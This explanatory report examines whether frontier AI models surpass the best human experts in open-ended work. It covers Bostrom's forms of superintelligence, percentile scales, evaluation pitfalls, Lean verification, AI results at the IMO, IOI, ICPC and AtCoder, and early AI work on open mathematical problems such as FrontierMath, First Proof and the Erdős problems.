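# Do frontier AI models surpass the best human experts in open-ended work?

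## What would it mean for AI to surpass the best human experts?

Machines have long outdone people at particular tasks, such as arithmetic and chess. This report asks whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date (released or not), now surpass the best human experts in work where nobody has a list of the right answers, such as proving new theorems, designing algorithms or making scientific discoveries. The question became pressing in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI offered two readings. One is that AI may be close to superintelligence. The other is that the ability to settle a famous conjecture may carry over poorly beyond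 abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what "better" means and which humans the AI is better than.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general fields of thought. He described three forms of it, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions.

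Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His example is a digital copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. That estimate is about right, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of thinking.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A familiar small-scale case is a company that routinely builds airliners, which no employee could build alone. Bostrom counts firms, academic communities and even humankind as cognitive systems, so a collective superintelligence would have to outperform them too.

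A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The difference in quality is like that between a dog and the owners it watches play bridge. The dog would not learn the game even if it had more time or other dogs to help.

An AI could have one form of superintelligence without another. *Artificial Stupidity* points out that an AI on limited hardware could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality. The forms also suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps most when a task can be split into parts that they can work on separately.

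Bostrom argued that the differences between forms of superintelligence matter less in the long run than they seem to, because each form could in time produce the others. In the terms used in the reading group's notes, the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is suited to, but have the same "indirect reach", what each could eventually achieve by creating the others. For example, a fast mind of merely human quality could spend centuries of its own time designing a better mind, which could then do what the fast one could not. This makes the forms hard to tell apart by results alone, since a theorem looks the same whether one brilliant mind or a thousand ordinary ones proved it.

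Present systems make the distinction even less clear. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the advantages AI has over brains. For example, more computing power can speed up its reasoning, either by running one chain of thought faster or by running many at once. Developers can also copy a system together with its memory, and the copies can pool what they learn. The paper also notes that today's language models can read several books in seconds. That resembles Bostrom's sped-up brain, but his definition requires *all* that a human intellect can do, and reading is only part of that. For the same reason, a model that led the world only in mathematics would have surpassed the experts of one field without meeting any of the three definitions of superintelligence, though one could still ask whether its lead came from speed, numbers or quality.

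### Better than whom?

The most widely used scale for comparing AI with people comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by the share of people they outperform. From the second level upwards, it counts only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

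| Level | Performance | Example of a system at this level in one narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Language models of 2023, on short essays |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
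| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

The average professional is near the 50th percentile and the top expert is above the 99th, and in research that last one per cent matters a great deal. In a field of ten thousand trained specialists, a system at the 99th percentile still has a hundred people ahead of it, and they may well be the ones who settle the field's hard questions. A system rated "expert" on this scale is therefore still well short of surpassing the best experts.

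The choice of comparison group can change a result substantially. OpenAI's GPT-4 became known in 2023 for scoring at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. One Useful Thing, a newsletter, reports a re-analysis that put it at the 69th percentile of everyone who takes the exam and the 48th percentile of those who pass. Even Morris and colleagues use the wrong comparison group in one case. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but most people are not skilled at drawing.

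Announcements of "human-level" AI or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) usually rest on an even lower bar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Both are reasonable standards for generality, but an AI could meet either one and still be well below the best living number theorist.

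Above the top expert stands the whole expert community, which knows far more than any member of it, divides its labour and corrects its own mistakes over decades. "Outperforms 100% of humans" compares a system with people one at a time and leaves this comparator out. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) draws the distinction: an AI that combined the abilities of many people might outperform any single person on average across all fields, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". A little-known preprint, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), tries to build groups of experts into the measurement. It sets an AI against "expert ensembles" on the same tasks, with the same infrastructure and the same cap on cost, and computes for each family of tasks

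m = (q_AI − q_human) / σ,

where the two q's are the average quality of the work and σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The AI counts as superhuman in that family if m reaches a threshold such as 2. The equal conditions are the valuable part. The number m itself tells us how confident to be that a gap exists, and much less about how wide the gap is. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 25 tasks m reaches 2 at an average lead of 4 points, and with 2,500 tasks it does so at a lead of 0.4.

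### Why a fixed test cannot settle it

If the best human expert scores 96 on a 100-question exam and a model scores 100, the model has done better, but a model barely better than the expert would get the same score as one that could have answered a thousand harder questions. The percentile scale has the same ceiling, because no system can outperform more than 100% of humans. The best human performance is also hard to estimate, and the best of fifty volunteers is a poor substitute for the best person in the world. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and that it is difficult to put error bars on a maximum.

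An ordinary exam is also limited to questions people can already answer, because someone had to know the answers to write the marking key. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Research fields naturally keep producing new tasks.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the idea a formal shape. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the item at time T after seeing everything up to time t, and E for the average. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

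- Novelty: for any fixed t and any later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Whoever has seen more of the history predicts better.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because an observer who has learned that the picture is noise has nothing more to discover. If somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo meets both criteria over the course of its training. It kept finding moves that professionals would not have predicted, and people who studied its games got better. Hughes and colleagues still class it as a narrow superhuman system because it is confined to the rules of Go.

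Their definition concerns systems, but applied to a field of work, it suggests that a domain is open-ended when it has no fixed list of answers, people can always add new problems, methods and results, and each addition helps them understand the next. Mathematics and most of the sciences qualify. Under the learnability condition, a stream of correct results would not count as open-ended for a human observer if no human could learn anything from it.

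To surpass the best human experts in such a domain, an AI must beat the human frontier, meaning the best that the leading experts have achieved *or could achieve* with normal time and help. Their past achievements are on record, but nobody can observe what they could have achieved, such as what the best geometers would have found in five more years. Evidence about that has to come from the circumstances of each result.

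### Five questions to put to any result

1. Did the best human experts try, and fail?
2. Did the humans and the machine have comparable time, tools and money?
3. Who chose the problem, and who supplied the key idea?
4. Who checked the result?
5. How many failures went unreported?

An open problem is a precisely stated question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. Generations of specialists have tried and failed to solve some of these problems, while others remain open because nobody able to solve them ever spent a week on them. A machine that solves the neglected ones has shown diligence more than depth. A problem's fame is only a rough guide to how much effort experts have put into it. Leading mathematicians tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no way to approach it, according to IBTimes Australia's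 *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Equal conditions for people and AI are harder to arrange than they seem. Burnell and colleagues would give both the same instructions and access to the same tools. But they also think it is increasingly impractical to separate a model from the software around it, and they concede that this is awkward, because it resembles deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans should have AI tools too. They give the example of self-driving cars, for which a comparison with a driver who lacks every modern safety aid would not be very informative. The same reasoning applies to mathematicians, and once their "normal help" includes a frontier model, the standard set by the best humans changes too. Comparisons also depend on the attempt budget, which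 is the number of tries, the computing time and the money spent on a problem. If a model needed ten thousand parallel attempts and a specialist had one career, the model's success may be evidence of the collective form of superiority but little evidence of superior quality.

Humans and AI often share credit for an idea. Morris and colleagues distinguish levels of autonomy that help describe how the work was divided. An AI "consultant" does substantial work when a human calls on it, a "collaborator" shares in setting the goals, an "expert" drives the work while the human guides it or does subtasks, and an "agent" works alone. A person who picks a promising problem, recognises the right line of attack and discards the bad drafts has done much of what makes a researcher great. A theorem is therefore much stronger evidence that AI surpasses the best experts if the AI did those things itself.

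Outside checks matter because the companies that sell the models also announce many of the results. Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the outcomes. How much an outsider can check depends on the field. Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, and testing a claim in biology may take months of laboratory work.

If a model could solve only 2% of open problems, its makers could try a thousand and still have about twenty successes to publish. This selection effect makes published successes a weak guide to what a model does reliably. A single success is an even weaker guide because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the same system can give "wildly different results" when it repeats a task. Human researchers also leave failures unpublished, and a valid proof is still valid however many other attempts failed. But the failures matter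 for judging how often the model would beat the experts, and whether it could do so when someone else picks the problem.

### What Lean can and cannot check

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write proofs that a machine can verify. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), dates the project to 2013. Users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. This kind of checking proved useful before AI wrote any notable proofs. In 2020, Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked people who write machine-checkable proofs to verify one of his own because nobody else knew his subject well enough to vouch for it, and they confirmed it half a year later, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts.

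Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, but not that the theorem is the one people had in mind. In May 2025 a user of the Lean community's chat forum announced a verified equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, and another user pointed to a line whose own comment called it a "stub", or placeholder, for the zeta function, which is what the hypothesis is about. With a placeholder there, every step can be sound and the theorem can still be about something else. The best protection is a formal statement that other people wrote beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described one for the Riemann hypothesis, in Mathlib, sixteen months before Alpöge released his proof. A proof that passes Lean's check also may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. A computer can accept millions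 of lines that no person has read, and a mathematician who wants to use the proof's main idea elsewhere still has to find it in those lines.

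## Has AI beaten the best humans in mathematics and programming contests?

Some comparisons between AI and humans are easier in contests than in research, because the problems are new, both work on the same ones, often within the same time limit, and the organisers publish the human scores. Since 2024, AI companies have used the large student olympiads as public tests of reasoning, and in mathematics they have gone from just missing a gold medal to claiming perfect scores. However, most of the human opponents in these contests are students, and a perfect score leaves no room for a further lead. In July 2025, a human won the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which avoids both limits because it pits AI against adult specialists and has no practical maximum score.

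### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for people under 20 who have not yet started university. Each country sends a team of six, who work alone on problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Contestants must give a complete proof, and a correct final answer without one earns few points.

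The first serious AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) came in 2024, from two specialised Google DeepMind systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program for symbolic geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one below the gold-medal cut-off, which 58 of that year's 609 contestants reached. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the systems needed two to three days of computing, far longer than contestants get.

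In 2025 the conditions were much closer to those the students faced. Google DeepMind entered a version of its Gemini model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. OpenAI tested an unreleased experimental model. It had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, according to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Both models scored 35 out of 42, with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and none on Problem 6.

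Google's and OpenAI's results had different graders. The Express Tribune reported that the IMO coordinated officially with some AI developers for the first time that year, and that its judges certified those companies' results, including Google's. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and, in remarks carried by NDTV (2025), called the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Three former IMO medallists marked the proofs from OpenAI's model. Nobody has shown that their marks were wrong, but OpenAI chose the graders itself.

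Even certified scores suffer from a selection effect if companies can withhold poor results. The discussion around *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raised the point that a student who gets zero on a problem has that mark published, while it was unclear what the IMO would disclose about the companies.

### How good was 35 points?

A larger share of contestants than usual won gold in 2025. The IMO aims to give gold to about the top twelfth of contestants, but it doesn't break ties. International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* lists 72 gold medals among 630 contestants, or 11.4%, with a cut-off of 35 points. The forum user ilreb (2026) quotes a blog post saying that this was the highest share since 1981 and that 46 contestants scored exactly 35. The other 26 gold medallists scored higher and therefore beat both AI systems, and five of them had perfect scores.

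The AI systems' pattern of marks was ordinary for a strong student. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows that three of the six members of the British team, which came 16th of 110 countries, also got full marks on the first five problems and zero on the sixth. The best AI systems of July 2025 were therefore level with half of a good national team and behind the best teenagers in the world.

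The AI systems fell behind the best contestants on Problem 6, where they scored zero. Only six contestants solved it fully and 55 more scored any points on it, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The other 569, about 90% of the field, also scored zero. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes the problem as very hard, with long solutions that require creativity and abstraction, and notes that the models could not even find the right final answer. Epoch AI calls Problem 5 straightforward, because the obvious approach works. So the 2025 systems solved the problems where standard methods worked and failed on the one that most needed a new idea, but one problem is too few to establish that they lacked creativity.

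When OpenAI's model failed to solve the hardest problem, it gave "no answer" instead of inventing a proof, as Noam Brown of OpenAI recalled in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. That matters outside contests too, because a mathematician can spend days checking a false proof.

These models were also unavailable to the public at the time. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competition problems that they cannot have seen, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same IMO. None solved Problem 1, the easiest for humans. That problem is somewhat geometric, and Epoch AI suggests that language models struggle with such problems because they lack spatial intuition.

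### The perfect scores of 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July, and two Chinese companies announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42. The systems were Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Dots-note-3.0 was the lightest model in its family, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

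The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to return their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers then graded its solutions and that the rules banned all human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that this included giving hints, editing answers and choosing among several solutions from the same system. The ban on choosing prevents people from helping with the mathematics, but it still allows a system to write many drafts and pick one itself. Neither company gave enough detail for outsiders to compare model size, computing power or the number of attempts.

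An entry from the chip company NVIDIA shows what can lie behind such a score. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe how it scored 30 points, one above the gold cut-off, with official IMO graders. The system used only natural language, with no formal prover, tools or internet access. For each problem it worked as follows:

1. Three versions of one language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote 384 attempted proofs.
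2. Two of those versions judged each proof 16 times in all. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were favourable.
3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best ones, added the judges' criticisms and generated 192 revisions. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds in total.
4. A larger panel then compared the finalists and chose the one to submit.

The whole run produced about 2.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and used about 4,800 hours of processor time. That is equivalent to about 530 NVIDIA processors running at once for two sessions of four and a half hours. Students get the same amount of time, but the comparison is hardly fair because one person can't make nearly as many attempts.

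Even so, the extra attempts didn't help NVIDIA's system solve the hard problems. It found its four complete proofs within the first 76 minutes, then made no progress before the deadline. It scored one point each on Problems 3 and 6. When the team let the search continue, the system's answer to Problem 3 did not improve, but after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a better proof of Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

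### Did other models solve all six?

Several groups gave the 2026 problems to leading models outside the official process. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers, so these scores are much weaker evidence than a mark from the IMO.

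NVIDIA's experience gives a reason for the caution. Its system's own judges and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both gave the entry about 32 points, while the IMO's graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the AI judges gave credit to proofs that the human graders thought worth one point. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that AI judges seem to miss the same flaws, in which case adding more judges would not fix the error.

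*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) applied a stricter test, running five models on the problems after the contest. Each solution earned seven points if its proof was complete and zero if any essential step was unproven. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the software under test. Weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen runs.

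A single model's score varies with the test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, to which Das had given 42, scored only 35 in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by Cline, a company that sells coding software. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. Cline's figures are each model's best scores, so they don't show how often a model would do as well. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect paper cost $3.23, and a small DeepSeek model scored 30, enough for gold, for 12 cents. The median human contestant scored 16.

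Lean provides the best check on whether the proofs are right, because a generous grader cannot inflate the result. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, built a system in which one AI agent writes a solution and a second reviews it without seeing the first one's reasoning. A program called Comparator then checks the Lean proof against a trusted statement of the problem from the company Axiom Math. The system proved all six problems, whether it used GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3.

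Zhang and colleagues ran the test themselves, however, and let each run continue until the reviewer accepted the work or the run reached its resource limits, so the conditions differed from those in an exam hall. They published in October, about three months after the contest, though they say that none of the solutions had leaked to the models. The result is strong evidence that AI systems of 2026 could prove everything on the exam, but weaker evidence that these particular systems could have done so under contest conditions.

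| Year | System | Score | Time | Form of the proofs | Graders | Contestants who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 2–3 days | Formal, after translation by hand | Two mathematicians | 58 of 609 |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini with Deep Think | 35 | 4.5 hours a day | Natural language | IMO | 26 of 630 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 4.5 hours a day | Natural language | Three former medallists | 26 of 630 |
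| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | 4.5 hours a day | Natural language | IMO | At most 55 of 666 |
| 2026 | Celia and dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Limit set by the organisers | Written for human graders | IMO, by the companies' account | None of 666 (7 level) |

Taken at face value, the 2026 scores put AI level with the best contestants. Asharq Al-Awsat rightly objects to the claim that AI surpassed all humans, since seven students also got the maximum mark of 42. The scores therefore can't show whether AI was better than those seven.

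Zhang and colleagues report that AxiomProver, a system from Axiom Math, also produced Lean proofs of all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Their own system and one from the company Harmonic have each solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems written in Lean. Those results are weaker evidence than results on a new contest, because solutions to old Putnam problems have been in books and on the internet for years.

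### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. On each of two days, secondary-school students have five hours to solve three problems by writing programs that must give correct answers quickly on hidden test cases. Each problem is worth 100 points, with partial credit, so the maximum is 600.

OpenAI's first attempt, in 2024, shows how much a limit on submissions can matter. The company entered a version of its o1 model that had extra training in programming. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and a selection procedure chose which to submit. With the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. When OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold threshold. Under the stricter limit, the selection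 procedure had often missed the model's best programs.

By 2025 OpenAI no longer needed the relaxed rules. It entered several general-purpose reasoning models in the IOI's online track for AI, with the usual limits of five hours a day and 50 submissions. The models had a basic terminal but no internet access. OpenAI reported a gold-level score that only five of the 330 human contestants beat. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that openly available models could also reach gold level on the 2025 problems. The method used there generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike and ranked the groups.

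Zhang and colleagues report that their agents scored the maximum of 600 points on the 2026 problems, both with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Kimi K3. The agents could write their own test cases and run their code before submitting it. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment themselves, outside the official contest, but the programming site Codeforces graded the programs on hidden tests. The score depended partly on the software around the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than 600 with OpenAI's own tools for long tasks.

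In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three that share one computer. Teams at the World Finals have five hours. A program earns credit only if it passes every test, and teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve. Ties go to the team with the lower total time, which includes a penalty for each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves.

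The 2025 World Finals, held in Baku, had 12 problems. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. OpenAI's models solved all 12 within the same five hours. GPT-5 produced the accepted solutions to 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the hardest. OpenAI said that the hardest took nine submissions and the other 11 passed on the first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which Zhang and colleagues note would have placed it second among the human teams.

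This was a clearer win than anything at the IMO, because the AI solved more problems than every human team and did so a year before the perfect mathematics scores. OpenAI did not say how much computing it used. Three students who share a keyboard can type only one program at a time, while a company can run many copies of a model on all 12 problems at once, which is a large advantage in a five-hour contest. The result doesn't show how the models would have done against the same students with a week to think.

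### A contest with no perfect score

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, holds a different sort of competition for what it calls heuristic problems. These are optimisation tasks, such as planning routes or schedules, with too many possible answers for anyone to find the best one in the time available. Contestants write a program that finds as good an answer as it can, and AtCoder runs it on many test cases and adds up the scores. A better program always gets a better score, so two excellent entries need not tie.

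The human field is also stronger for this comparison than at the student olympiads. For the World Tour Finals, AtCoder invites the twelve people who did best in its heuristic contests over the previous year. Many are adults who have practised this kind of problem for a decade or more. They work on one problem for ten hours and can see the provisional standings throughout.

In July 2025 OpenAI sponsored the event in Tokyo and entered a model as an extra contestant. The task was to guide a group of robots across a 30-by-30 grid with as few commands as possible. Contestants could add walls and give one command to several robots at once, so doing well depended on choosing which robots to move together. OpenAI's model came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who had once worked at OpenAI. His lead was about 5.5% in the provisional results and grew to about 9.5% when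 AtCoder ran the full set of tests.

Psyho's win showed that one person could still beat OpenAI's AtCoder entry in a long contest where the human had time to change approach. But the entry's second place is arguably more impressive than OpenAI's IMO score of the same month, because only one of the world's best specialists beat it, whereas 26 teenagers outscored its IMO model.

The result is also dated, since it came before GPT-5. In December 2025 an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, a four-hour event with about 800 human entrants. A four-hour contest favours whoever can write and test programs fastest, and the ten-hour final is a better test of whether a person can find an approach that the machine misses. Heuristic contests in general suit AI because a program can score each attempt automatically. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system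 for improving algorithms, relies on the same kind of feedback.

### What contest results say about the best experts

The contestants at the IMO and IOI are exceptionally able, but they have not yet been to university, and few of the ICPC's students have done much research. Matching the best of them therefore doesn't prove that AI matches the best mathematicians or computer scientists. Professionals don't enter these contests, so nobody knows how they would do. Some might lose to the teenagers, who have trained for years to solve this kind of problem quickly.

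Contest problems also differ from research problems. The person who sets a contest problem already knows a solution, and contestants know that a short one exists. If their argument grows long and complicated, they can guess that it is the wrong approach and start again, whereas a research mathematician in the same position may have to continue for months without knowing whether the statement is even true. Contestants also don't have to decide which questions are worth asking.

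Speed matters far more in a contest than in most research. If a person needed two days to solve a problem and a machine needed twenty minutes, a contest would give the machine seven points and the person none. Speed could account for a good part of AI's advantage at the ICPC.

The 2026 IMO results suggest that speed and the number of attempts do not fully explain the differences between models. NVIDIA's system made hundreds of attempts at Problem 3, using nearly 1,400 hours of processor time, and earned one point. The weaker models in the AutoFyn test failed the problem every time. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved it as part of an exam paper that cost $3.23 to run. The weaker models could not make up the difference with more attempts. Students also solved Problem 3, so some humans already had the ability that separated the stronger models from the weaker ones.

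Contest scores were also a poor guide to research ability in the summer of 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's report on the perfect IMO scores mentions a study in which every model scored below 10% on 25 private research problems. That figure was out of date by October, when a paper on olympiads by Zhang and colleagues opened by describing an OpenAI system's Lean-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations.

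## When did AI begin to solve open problems in mathematics?

General-purpose AI models were solving minor open problems by January 2026, and in May 2026 one disproved a well-known 80-year-old conjecture. Until then, the hardest tests of mathematical ability had mostly used problems whose authors already knew the answers. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both announcing results on questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

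### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Every problem has a definite answer, such as a whole number or a formula. The model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, and it doesn't have to provide a proof.

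The best model scored about 5% when FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a later test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, or 40 of the 41 private problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

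The scores at the start and end of this rise come from different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version of 12 June, Epoch AI fixed or removed 42% of all the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. Some early scores may therefore be too low, because a model with the right answer would get no credit if the answer key was wrong. But the models of July 2025 also failed nearly all of the 31 Tier 4 problems that needed no correction.

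OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores show no sign of this, since it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld.

### First Proof

In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set a test that was closer to research. It posed ten questions from the unpublished work of eleven mathematicians, who kept the answers encrypted for about a week so that nobody could look them up. Each question required a full proof of a lemma, a smaller theorem that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. The mathematicians had already solved all ten, so even a perfect score would not have put AI ahead of them.

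The rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI, without human suggestions or prodding, but the organisers did not enforce the rules or grade the entries. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round as an informal experiment.

The organisers also tried publicly available models themselves, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, according to The Sociable. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof of Problem 9 already existed. An archived web page contained a sketch of the proof of Problem 1, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

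OpenAI did better with an unreleased model still in training. Its chief scientist first said that six of the ten proofs were probably correct. Six days after publishing the proofs, OpenAI accepted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its proof of Problem 2 was wrong, and claimed five correct proofs. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of its proofs.

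OpenAI's attempts involved more human help than the rules seem to allow. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI also said that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably have solved many of the problems in a week. The result therefore showed that an AI could do some of the everyday work of research mathematics, but not that it could do this work better than mathematicians.

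A second round in June had stricter rules, ten new problems and paid expert graders. Only publicly available models and systems built on them could enter. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems, and a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The counts are uncertain because some proofs were borderline between needing minor and major repairs. The ETH and Aarhus system used the same ChatGPT model but could also use models from Anthropic and Google when it got stuck. An AI solved one problem with a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

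In a third round in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and the best system solved nine (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

### The first Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, often with a cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. The site lists a problem as open if Bloom knows of no solution, but one may exist in a forgotten paper.

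That led to an embarrassing mistake in October 2025, when OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found ten papers in which people had already solved them. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*.

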